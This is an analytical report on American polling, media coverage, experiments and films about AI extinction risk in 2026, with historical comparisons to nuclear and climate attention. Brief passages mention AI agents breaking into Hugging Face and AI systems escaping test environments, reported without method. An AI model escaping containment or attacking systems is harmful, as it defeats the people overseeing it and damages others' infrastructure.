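About two weeks after the Politico poll, Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The ten-point difference between the polls doesn't show that alarm had grown, because Public First asked how big the risk was and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be terrible could answer "very low" to the first question and "concerned" to the second.

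YouGov's wording is ambiguous in the same way, since people who say they are concerned about a possibility may mean that it is likely or that it would be terrible. This matters less when comparing surveys in a series, because they all share the ambiguity.

Naming a danger also seems to make people more worried about it. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without singling out AI, and 41% were concerned. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it was slightly lower than the 43% for AI in 2023. YouGov ran the two surveys at different times, so this is only suggestive. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring survey, 1,099 people could choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" while 47% chose "concerned".

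The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of voters on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding the "significant" and "moderate" answers gives 61% on the right and 72% on the left. The gap was wider a few days later in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Yet CBS News, whose poll YouGov conducted the same week, reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship. Many Republicans may share the worry but be less willing to call it very serious, perhaps because Trump had called the danger a hoax.

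### Awareness without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of extinction risks, measures awareness of AI risk with a question that doesn't mention AI. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk from AI, but not anyone who writes only "technology". In each round it surveys about 300 American adults recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys.

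In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, 7% passed the test. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. With 300 people in each round, the margin of error for a difference between rounds is roughly five or six points, so the rise from 15% to 24% is probably real. That rise can't be attributed to any single event, because it could have happened at any time between the two rounds.

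Searches for existential risk rose sharply and then collapsed between April 2023 and April 2024, but awareness was no lower at the end of that period than at the start. This makes sense because people don't immediately forget a topic when they stop searching for it. The comparison could still have missed a brief peak in awareness in the summer of 2023.

Readers of the group's results objected that someone might know all about the risk from AI and still think three other dangers more likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. The group itself calls its method rough and admits that some participants don't take every question seriously. It says the 24% isn't very meaningful by itself, but has more confidence in the upward trend. People who answer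 surveys for money online may also hear more about AI than most Americans do.

Awareness also doesn't show salience, because the survey question itself brings up extinction. If someone asked Dana how humanity might end, she might well remember the headline and write "AI", even though she usually worries about petrol.

### Which problems people put first

Gallup telephones random adults across the country and asks, without suggesting answers, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), 28% of 1,200 people named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% inflation. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in April and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July.

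In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named technology in both August and September, or about 12 people in a sample of 1,200. The share was already 1% before Coxon resigned and was no higher in the month of his warning. But the September interviews began a week before his post, so many respondents may have answered before it appeared.

Some answers about AI could be in other categories, since a person who says that AI is taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July, so that category could include few answers about AI.

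Competition from the economy doesn't fully explain the low figure. The share of people naming an economic problem fell from 38% in August to 31% in September, which in Wlezien's account should have made it easier for AI to come first, but the share naming technology didn't change. This is a weak test, because people can name more than one problem.

Polls closer to the election found the same priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), which Gallup published five days before the vote, listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top issues. Voters in the CBS News exit poll (2026) chose their most important issue from a list, and the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy.

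Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above. The question was about the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, and people can expect AI to become a serious problem by 2031 without thinking it is one of the biggest problems now. They can also count AI among several top concerns without ranking it first.

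The choice of question can therefore produce almost any level of alarm:

| What people said | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, late September 2026 | 73% |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 63% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (AI not mentioned) | Existential Risk Observatory, latest round | 24% |
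| Technology is the country's most important problem (no list) | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% |

### Why believers in extinction don't vote on it

More people say they are concerned about AI than name it as the biggest problem, partly because a person can have many concerns but only one biggest problem. If AI were the fourth-biggest worry of every person in a country, 100% would say they were concerned about it and 0% would name it as the biggest problem, even if everyone understood the questions and answered sincerely.

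This doesn't explain why possible human extinction ranks fourth and not first. The best evidence is a national survey that asked the same people about both extinction and their top issues, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). It polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

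That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and made AI a priority. They were about 7% of the 27% who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who made AI a priority. Believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity therefore made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a top issue. The other 4% of voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction likely and were presumably concerned about jobs, children or something else. These figures are approximate, but the gap between 27% and 2% is far too large to be explained by rounding.

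Jain argues that the danger is theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

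The comparison works better for jobs than for extinction. If AI causes mass unemployment, voters can change their priorities afterwards, but they can't after an extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to change their minds first. The break-in at Hugging Face was a candidate, but Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% after it.

In September 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, far below the share of Americans who said they worried about human survival. The gap probably reflects how people answer the two questions more than how worried they are. They seem to answer a question about their own job by thinking of what they do all day, and a question about human survival by saying what seems sensible, since few want to tell an interviewer that the end of humanity doesn't concern them.

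### How researchers sorted the news

People often describe the last decade as a shift in the meaning of "AI risk", from extinction to jobs, children and deepfakes. Several studies have sorted news about AI by the kind of danger it describes, and they don't support a simple replacement. Their rules differ a great deal:

| Study | What it sorted | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 American newspaper articles, 2009–2018 | Threats were the main topic | 9% |
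| *Setting the AI Agenda* | 74 Swedish opinion pieces, up to October 2023 | The main argument was about long-term risk | 15% |
| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | News about AI's harms, in North America | The risk was existential | 6.7% |
| The same study | News about AI's harms, in Europe | The risk was existential | 9.0% |

The three studies in this table measured different things, so their figures don't show a rise to 15% followed by a fall. "Threats" in the first study covers more than extinction. The Swedish study looked only at opinion pieces, where a professor who fears extinction can be published without having any news to report. Its 15% is a share of all 74 pieces, including 32 that made no argument about risk. Of the other 42, 11 were about long-term risk, or 26%. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* is the only one of the three that started from coverage of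 harm, so the 26% is the fairer comparison with its figures. On that comparison, Swedish opinion writers were about three times as likely to discuss long-term risk as the European press was to report on existential risk.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* counted an article as mentioning danger if it used the vocabulary of warnings, which is why more than a third of articles qualified even before ChatGPT's release. This method can't distinguish a warning that AI will kill everyone from a warning that it will help students cheat, and it could also count an article about software that issues flood warnings. The rise the paper found after the release therefore provides little evidence about which harms alarmed journalists.

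None of these studies found that extinction was the danger news about AI usually discussed. In the newspapers that Chuan and colleagues read, job loss and privacy were already more common subjects than extinction years before ChatGPT's release, and the 2026 study of three leading American dailies found little interest in speculative futures. Coverage was never mainly about extinction, so it can't have moved away from it in the way people describe. Hawking's warning in 2014 and the one-sentence statement in 2023 made extinction the best-known danger for a while, but even then it was a small part of what newspapers printed about AI.

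After the Raine lawsuit, the best-known cases of ordinary harm from AI involved chatbots and children rather than biased algorithms and privacy. Layoffs also made the old worry about jobs more concrete. Measuring these changes would require coding news from 2014, 2023 and 2026 by the same rules, and no study has done that.

### Which harm people fear most

In polls that compare dangers, extinction usually ranks well down the list. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, about twice the share who feared it would end the human race. When Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose between messages about AI, those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst.

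The 15-country survey is an exception. The fears that came up most often were job loss, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media reports that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Loss of control needn't mean extinction, but it is much closer to Hawking's fear than to worries about deepfakes. Many people still seem to think of AI taking over when asked what frightens them, even though they say they care more about misinformation when both are on a list.

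Clearer Thinking's study, by Travis M., compared 16 concerns about AI. Participants worried least about the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer, and this was the only concern that stood clearly apart from the rest. Participants' backgrounds hardly helped to predict how worried they were. All the factors in the researchers' model, including politics, together explained only 8% of the variation, and the few that mattered, such as being a woman, had very modest effects. These results give little support to the idea that programmers worry about extinction while everyone else worries about jobs.

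### Did the newer harms push extinction out?

Fear of extinction rose along with fears about jobs and children, which suggests that those fears did not replace it. In 2025, YouGov found that concern about the end of the human race had grown since March, and that the share of people very concerned about particular effects of AI had grown by less. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure rose from 15% to 24% over a period when most of the new publicity was about other harms.

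Worry about jobs changed less steadily. Over the same months of 2025, YouGov found that fewer Americans expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry, whereas a rise would be expected if worry about jobs were replacing worry about extinction. By the summer of 2026 job worries were growing again, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey from 22 to 28 June.

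Fear of losing jobs to AI and fear of extinction also tend to occur in the same people. CBS News found that those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. This counts against a strong version of the finite pool of worry, in which fear for one's job would leave less room for fear of extinction. The finding isn't decisive, because some people are gloomy about everything and CBS News interviewed each respondent only once.

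So the newer harms have mostly joined extinction as meanings of "AI risk" rather than replacing it. Extinction is now probably not the one most people would mention first.

Extinction returned to the front of the news in September 2026, but polls from those weeks don't show that it overtook other harms in public concern. In both the Quinnipiac and CBS News polls, more people worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI acting by itself. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought companies hadn't done enough to prevent "serious harm to society", but the question didn't specify the harm.

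Despite the alarm, most people in the CBS News poll still said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose that same week, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. Many Americans evidently want both, and put safety first only when made to choose.

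## Films, television and experiments on exposure to warnings

Polls can't show whether a warning makes people worry, because people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. Experiments that randomly assign who reads the warning can show this, but few researchers have run any on AI risk. The largest tested a narrower question, whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing.

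### The distraction claim

In 2023 many critics claimed that attention to extinction risk crowds out attention to other harms from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes Nature's editorial from that June, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A week after the editorial, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that people worried about extinction were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". The analysis of Google searches that year found no general pattern of crowding out, but it couldn't control what people read.

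*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Participants were split into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them.

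Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened. Reading about extinction had these effects:

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
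| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests.

The −0.42 in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction in the table. The third experiment had more participants and found a small rise instead. Its published P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a very small one is still plausible. It could also matter that half the participants in the second experiment were British and each participant rated a single statement about immediate harms, while the Americans in the third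 rated several.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Emma Hoes was more careful in the university's press release, which SciTechDaily republished as *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Participants rated the impact of existential risks, such as human extinction, about as high as that of immediate risks, such as biased software. Many people probably gave a high number to anything that sounded bad, which suggests that the impact scale was too crude to detect small shifts.

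Critics can also reply that the distraction happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the research. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This reply is fair, since a foundation can't spend the same grant on both extinction risk and deepfakes, even though a reader can worry about both. But the claim that the public was losing interest in present harms is a separate one, and the experiments give it little support.

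### News articles, before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory had run simpler tests a year earlier, in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans, divided them into seven groups of 50, and showed each group a different news item, either an article or a video. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the most likely causes of human extinction, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

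All the items seemed to raise awareness of the risk. About half the people who read or watched the items from The Economist, CNN and CNBC showed more awareness afterwards, as did about half of those who read Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time. For two items from Fox News, the share was around 30%. Average concern rose by 1.5 points for The Economist and CNN, and by 0.7 for the Fox News video.

These tests had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from the survey itself. Suppose a participant first lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, then reads that AI may kill everyone and answers the same question again. They can see what the survey is about, so they may write "AI" even if the article did not convince them.

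A control group would have helped separate the effect of reading about AI from the effect of answering the same questions twice. In a hypothetical case, if concern rose by 1.5 points among people who read about AI and by 0.5 among people who read about gardening, the AI article's effect would be 1 point, but a test without the gardening group would put it at 1.5. Hoes and Gilardi compared groups instead of asking people twice, though their participants could also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

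The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. Its own results give a reason to doubt this, because Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average estimate of extinction from AI by 11 percentage points, while another Time article raised it by only about 4. Readers presumably trusted the magazine equally, so the difference must have come from the articles or from the two groups of 50 participants. Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, co-wrote the article with the smaller effect, so the group did report a poor result of its own.

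A rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 6% of the scale's range, while the Observatory's rises in concern were between 7% and 15%. The Observatory's rises may have been larger because its participants read a whole article or watched a video instead of reading five headlines, or because its study had no control group. In either case, a single warning changed the average person's views only modestly.

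### How long the effect lasts

Almost nothing is known about how long such effects last for AI. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and the Observatory says it looked only at short-term effects. People who give a higher rating minutes after reading an article may return to their earlier one within days.

Research on political advertising suggests that the effect could fade quickly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber and colleagues randomly varied how much a candidate for governor of Texas advertised in different parts of the state. The advertisements raised his support, but most of the gain soon disappeared. But political advertisements are familiar and easily forgotten, while the idea that AI could kill everyone may be entirely new to some people.

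Unprompted awareness of extinction from AI lasted longer than the 2023 rise in searches. Most people had probably come across the idea several times by then, so this doesn't show that a single article has a lasting effect.

### What a film might do

Films reach people who would never read an article about AI safety, and they hold attention for longer than an article does.

One way films can draw attention to AI risk is by giving journalists and campaigners an occasion to raise it. Hawking and his co-authors used *Transcendence* this way in 2014. Their argument didn't depend on the film, and they could have used another occasion.

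Films also supply images and plots for news coverage of AI risk. In 2012, when there was no real disaster to illustrate, British tabloids were writing about "Terminator studies" at Cambridge. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly regretted the influence of such stories. They thought popular culture had polarised views of AI and drawn attention away from what the technology could currently do. One said that the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books made superintelligence easy to talk about, but didn't make it the greatest risk. These are opinions, and the interviewers didn't measure how films or stories affected the public.

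A familiar film can also lead people to discuss something other than catastrophic risk. In May 2024 many people compared OpenAI's new voice assistant to the one in *Her*, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Sam Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the film's title. The argument that followed was mostly about Johansson's voice.

Finally, a film may reach someone in power. The best-known case for AI is the report that *Mission: Impossible* added to President Biden's worries. But the film came out in July 2023, two months after the heads of the leading AI companies visited the White House, so it can't have started his government's interest. It is impossible to know from one anecdote whether the film made his order on AI stricter.

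### "The AI Doc" in March and September

Audiences could see *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* both before and during the alarm of September 2026, which makes it closer to a natural experiment than most films. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what AI would mean for his child. LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*, a Greek preview, reports that more than 40 people appear in the film, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

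The film opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Hindustan Times calls its reception mixed and quotes Roher as saying he "had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact". Critics weren't the main reason it fell short of his expectations. According to LiFO, most reviews were favourable, including one in Variety that found the film frightening and necessary, though the New York Times thought it confused more than it clarified.

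The film's audience was too small to noticeably raise the share of Americans who were worried about AI. It took $646,020 in its first weekend on 786 screens, and $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $11 a ticket, the two-week total represents around 115,000 people, or fewer than one American adult in 2,000. Even if every viewer had become worried for the first time, the share of worried Americans would have risen by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

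Documentaries had been doing badly in cinemas for five years, which explains some of the AI documentary's weak opening. But TheWrap's *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years* reports that a documentary about the convicted entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes took about $15 million on 855 screens in its opening weekend that autumn, about 21 times as much per screen as the AI film. The two films aren't closely comparable, because the Holmes film had nearly unanimous praise and a well-known comedian as co-director. Still, people were willing to pay to see a documentary that year, and few of them chose the one about AI.

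On 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon's post, *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders appear in the film, announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently (Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026)). That figure refers to people with access to the film, far fewer of whom watched it.

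*The AI Doc* didn't reach Netflix's worldwide list of the ten most popular English-language films that week. *Shrek* was tenth, with 2.2 million views, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026). *The AI Doc* had one day fewer than most of its competitors to collect views, and it wasn't available everywhere. The film's Netflix page, *The AI Doc* (2026), has carried a notice that it is unavailable in the visitor's country. The film could have done well in the United States without making the worldwide list.

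The list is also too demanding a test, because the film would have missed it even with two million views, more than fifteen times its cinema audience. Even a much larger audience in September wouldn't show that the alarm had helped, because watching a film at home on a service people already pay for is much easier than going to the cinema.

The film had been streaming on the American service Peacock since 15 May, before its September release on Netflix, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). The best comparison would be between its weekly Peacock audience in early summer and in the second week of September, before the Netflix release. If that audience multiplied in the week of Coxon's post, the news was sending people to the film.

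Roher's experience suggests the same. Friends and relatives began calling to ask his opinion of the risks during the week of the post, days before the film reached Netflix. Similarly, Antena 3 recommended the film to Romanians partly because AI systems had escaped from test environments since March, which made its warnings look more realistic.

### Two disaster films that researchers studied

Studies of older films give a better idea of what a successful film can do. On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons hit Kansas and Missouri. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), William Adams and colleagues interviewed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast, and found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy.

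One possible reason is that viewers already knew a nuclear war would be horrible. Another is that weeks of news coverage of the film may have influenced people before the first round of interviews. In that case a before-and-after design would understate the effect, whereas the Observatory's design probably overstated it.

President Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Like the story about Biden, this is evidence that a film can affect a leader's mood, but much weaker evidence that the film changed his policy. The film also did not start the wave of nuclear fear, since a huge crowd had already marched through New York against nuclear weapons in June 1982.

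In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after the film's release and published the results in the magazine *Environment* that year. Of those who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. People who were already concerned may have been more likely to see it, and even careful statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that.

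Even if the film caused the whole difference of 11 points, it would have raised the national share of concerned people by only about one point, because only about a tenth of American adults had seen it in the cinema. An ordinary poll could not detect a change that small, even though this was one of the year's biggest films. Leiserowitz also found that the film attracted more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the UN's climate panel, so it may have reached more people through the press than through cinemas.

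A British study, *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (Lowe and colleagues, 2006), questioned filmgoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards they were more concerned about climate change and keener to act on it, but less convinced that it would cause extreme events, perhaps because the events on screen were so implausible. A film about AI could have the same mixed effect if it made people more anxious but also led them to associate the danger with fiction.

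### Do films start waves?

The dates give little support to the idea that films start waves of attention to AI risk:

| Film or series | Released | Attention to extinction risk at the time |
|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | April 2014 | Hawking's article came within two weeks, but AI coverage had been growing for years |
| *Westworld* | October 2016 | No wave followed |
| *Slaughterbots* | November 2017 | No wave followed |
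| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | April 2018 | No wave followed, though Elon Musk paid for free streaming |
| *M3GAN* | January 2023 | Searches rose in the spring |
| *Mission: Impossible* | July 2023 | Searches had already peaked |
| *The AI Doc* | March 2026 | No wave until September |

*Westworld*, a series about robots that turn on their owners, drew a record audience for a first season on HBO, but no wave of attention to AI risk followed. This suggests that popular fiction about dangerous machines is not enough to set one off.

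*M3GAN*, a horror film about a murderous AI doll, came out before the peak in searches, so it could have contributed. But GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google all came between the film and the peak, and they explain it far better. The sequel also gives reason to doubt that audiences for such films grow with public concern. Political pressure over AI was growing in 2025, but TheWrap's *'F1' Speeds to $55.6 Million Opening; 'M3GAN 2.0' Crashes With $10.2 Million* reports that the sequel opened that year to a third of the original's $30.4 million. People mostly choose films for entertainment, and TheWrap attributes the weaker opening to a change from horror to comedy.

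Cinema films are also slow to make. Focus Features bought *The AI Doc* in October 2024, when talk of extinction had declined, and released it 17 months later. A film commissioned at the height of a wave will usually come out after attention has fallen, unless another wave has begun.

Streaming services can now produce documentaries faster. On 12 October 2026 Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a documentary about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Pozirekides (2026), in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, writes for Netflix that the series aims to arrive "at the height of the conversation", so it is designed to follow public attention. The documentary may still have made the incident more memorable. The agents had exchanged written messages, and the producers used AI to give the agents different voices, partly to convey the awe and surprise in their wording.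 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that presenting AI systems as human-like characters may make speculative dangers feel vivid, but adds that no one has established how much this matters.

Films about AI have mostly followed waves of attention or missed them. They may sometimes strengthen a wave that has already begun, particularly by giving the press another reason to cover the subject, but nobody has measured this for AI. The staggered release of *The AI Doc* could be used to test it. If searches about extinction fell more slowly after 15 September in countries where Netflix carried the film than in similar countries where it didn't, the film probably helped sustain attention.

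## Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as guides to whether attention lasts

Americans were losing interest in nuclear war when *Dr. Strangelove*, a comedy about it, reached cinemas in January 1964. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, quotes the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who complained that month that the "acute concern" of a year earlier had not lasted. It is too early to know whether the alarm of September 2026 will also fade, but enough time has passed to see what followed the waves of attention to nuclear war, climate change and Covid-19.

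### Nuclear war

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn about it. In 1946 physicists formed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to "arouse the American people" to the crisis their discoveries had caused, according to The Wilson Quarterly. That first wave had faded by about 1950.

The next wave lasted from 1954 to 1963, and repeated events kept it going. In 1954 an American test spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made Japanese fishermen ill. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk, which could worry even parents who didn't follow the arms race. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

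In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons then dropped steeply. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. By 1965 only 16% of people polled named war as the most urgent problem. Concern about war may have fallen less than this suggests, because pollsters could have counted "Vietnam" as a separate answer. But in 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

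Attention had shrunk far more than the danger had. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before.

Boyer, a historian, considered two popular explanations for this apathy and found them insufficient. One was that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, and the other was that the arms industry shaped public opinion. Both were as true in 1959 as in 1969, so neither can explain why attention changed. He proposed five causes instead:

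- Treaties made the danger look smaller, and calmer relations with the Soviet Union may really have made war less likely.
- Memories of Hiroshima faded, and with tests underground, television had nothing to show.
- Officials promised cheap power and medical wonders from the "peaceful atom".
- Strategists argued that nuclear weapons would prevent war, using theories that few outsiders could follow.
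- The Vietnam War took over activists' time, and the radical students of the New Left looked down on the older campaigns against the bomb.

Boyer doesn't rank these causes, but his dates help to separate them. The major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, over a year after the editor's complaint. Nuclear power gained momentum in the mid-1960s, and the government publicised its theory of deterrence most heavily towards the end of the decade. These three developments could have kept attention low but probably didn't start the fall. The treaty, the calmer relations and the end of visible tests all came around the time attention began to fall.

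Attention returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to fear of contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and renewed hostility between the superpowers. Older groups revived and new ones formed, and by 1980 many were uniting behind a proposal to freeze nuclear arsenals. The older groups had not kept the public interested in the meantime, and the best known, SANE, had dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. But having some experienced campaigners presumably made the third wave easier to organise. The wave subsided after the superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles and the Cold War ended.

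### Climate change

Mazur (2019), in *Global Warming in the Fickle News*, dates public concern about climate change to 1988 and notes that news coverage has since risen and fallen while warming has steadily worsened. The first wave peaked between 1989 and 1990. Dunwoody, in *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, summarises a study by Craig Trumbo that tracked newspapers, magazines, television and several audiences from 1981 to 1992 and found that all of its measures rose and fell together.

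Public awareness of the greenhouse effect outlasted the peak in concern about it. The share of Americans who had heard of it rose from 40% in 1987 to 86% a few years later. Concern peaked in 1989, when far more people were extremely concerned than moderately concerned, but by 1993 the two groups were the same size. The decline in coverage overlapped with the Gulf War and a recession, though the timing alone can't show that either caused it.

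The next peaks in climate coverage came in 2007 and 2009. Grist (2011) complained that the New York Times had cut its coverage sharply since 2006 and 2007. Physics Today reported another count, in which the number of climate articles in 2011 was nearly 42% below its 2009 peak. The fall followed the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty, and the publication of hacked emails between climate scientists a few weeks earlier. Anthony Watts, a blogger who rejects mainstream climate science, says the emails caused both the peak and the fall. But his site helped break that story, and big climate conferences have produced peaks without any scandal.

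The longest continuous count comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), which covers 131 newspapers, broadcasters and other sources in 59 countries. Combining the changes it has published over the years, with 2019 set at 100, gives roughly these levels:

| Year | Coverage (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 63 |
| 2016–2018 | Under 60 each year |
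| 2019 | 100 |
| 2020 | 77 |
| 2021 | 119 |
| 2022 | 106 |
| 2024 | 86 |
| 2025 | 74 |

News coverage of climate change dropped in 2020 as Covid-19 arrived, then rebounded in 2021 to its highest level since the count began in 2004. It took about three years to fall halfway back to its 2016–2018 level. Searches for existential risk from AI fell within months in 2023, although searches usually fade faster than news coverage.

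Monthly figures can give a very different impression from annual ones. University of Colorado Boulder's *Climate change news coverage reached all-time high, language to describe it shifting* (2021) reported that American coverage set a record in October and November 2021, around the UN conference in Glasgow. In December, coverage fell by 40% to 56% depending on the region, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory. Yet 2022 had more coverage than any year except 2021, so the December drop did not mean the wave was over. The rapid end of Jacob Coxon's thread on X is similarly poor evidence about attention to AI risk in 2027.

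The table offers some support for Downs's claim that the baseline rises after each wave. Coverage in 2025 was still at least a fifth higher than in 2016–2018, but it was lower than in 2007, 2008 or 2009. It was also still falling, so the apparent higher baseline may turn out to be part of a slow decline. In December 2025 coverage reached its lowest level since August 2016 in Europe and since February 2018 in North America.

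In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, the journalist Chris Mooney lists several events that may have displaced climate news, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the 2024 American election. The war in Ukraine can't explain much by itself, because it began in the year with the second-highest climate coverage. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) points to Donald Trump's return, after which climate fell from 2.2% of news content to 1.2%. The decline began before he returned to office, though he may well have deepened it. Media Matters counted over 1,300 minutes of climate coverage on American broadcast networks in both 2021 and 2022, 771 in 2024 and 505 in 2025.

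Mooney's other explanation is fatigue, partly because governments have made so little progress. He noticed that five leading American newspapers published only 362 climate articles in November 2025, although coverage usually spikes during the UN conference held that month. Evidently, a regular conference brings coverage only while editors find it interesting. The public may be less tired of the subject than editors are. WAMC's *Less climate news despite more climate trouble* (2026) reports that over 70% of people in international surveys typically say they are interested in news about climate and the environment, though they may not read it.

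### Covid-19

Covid-19 gives the clearest record of salience, because Gallup asked its question about the most important problem throughout the pandemic. These are some of the shares of Americans who named it:

| Month | Share |
|---|---|
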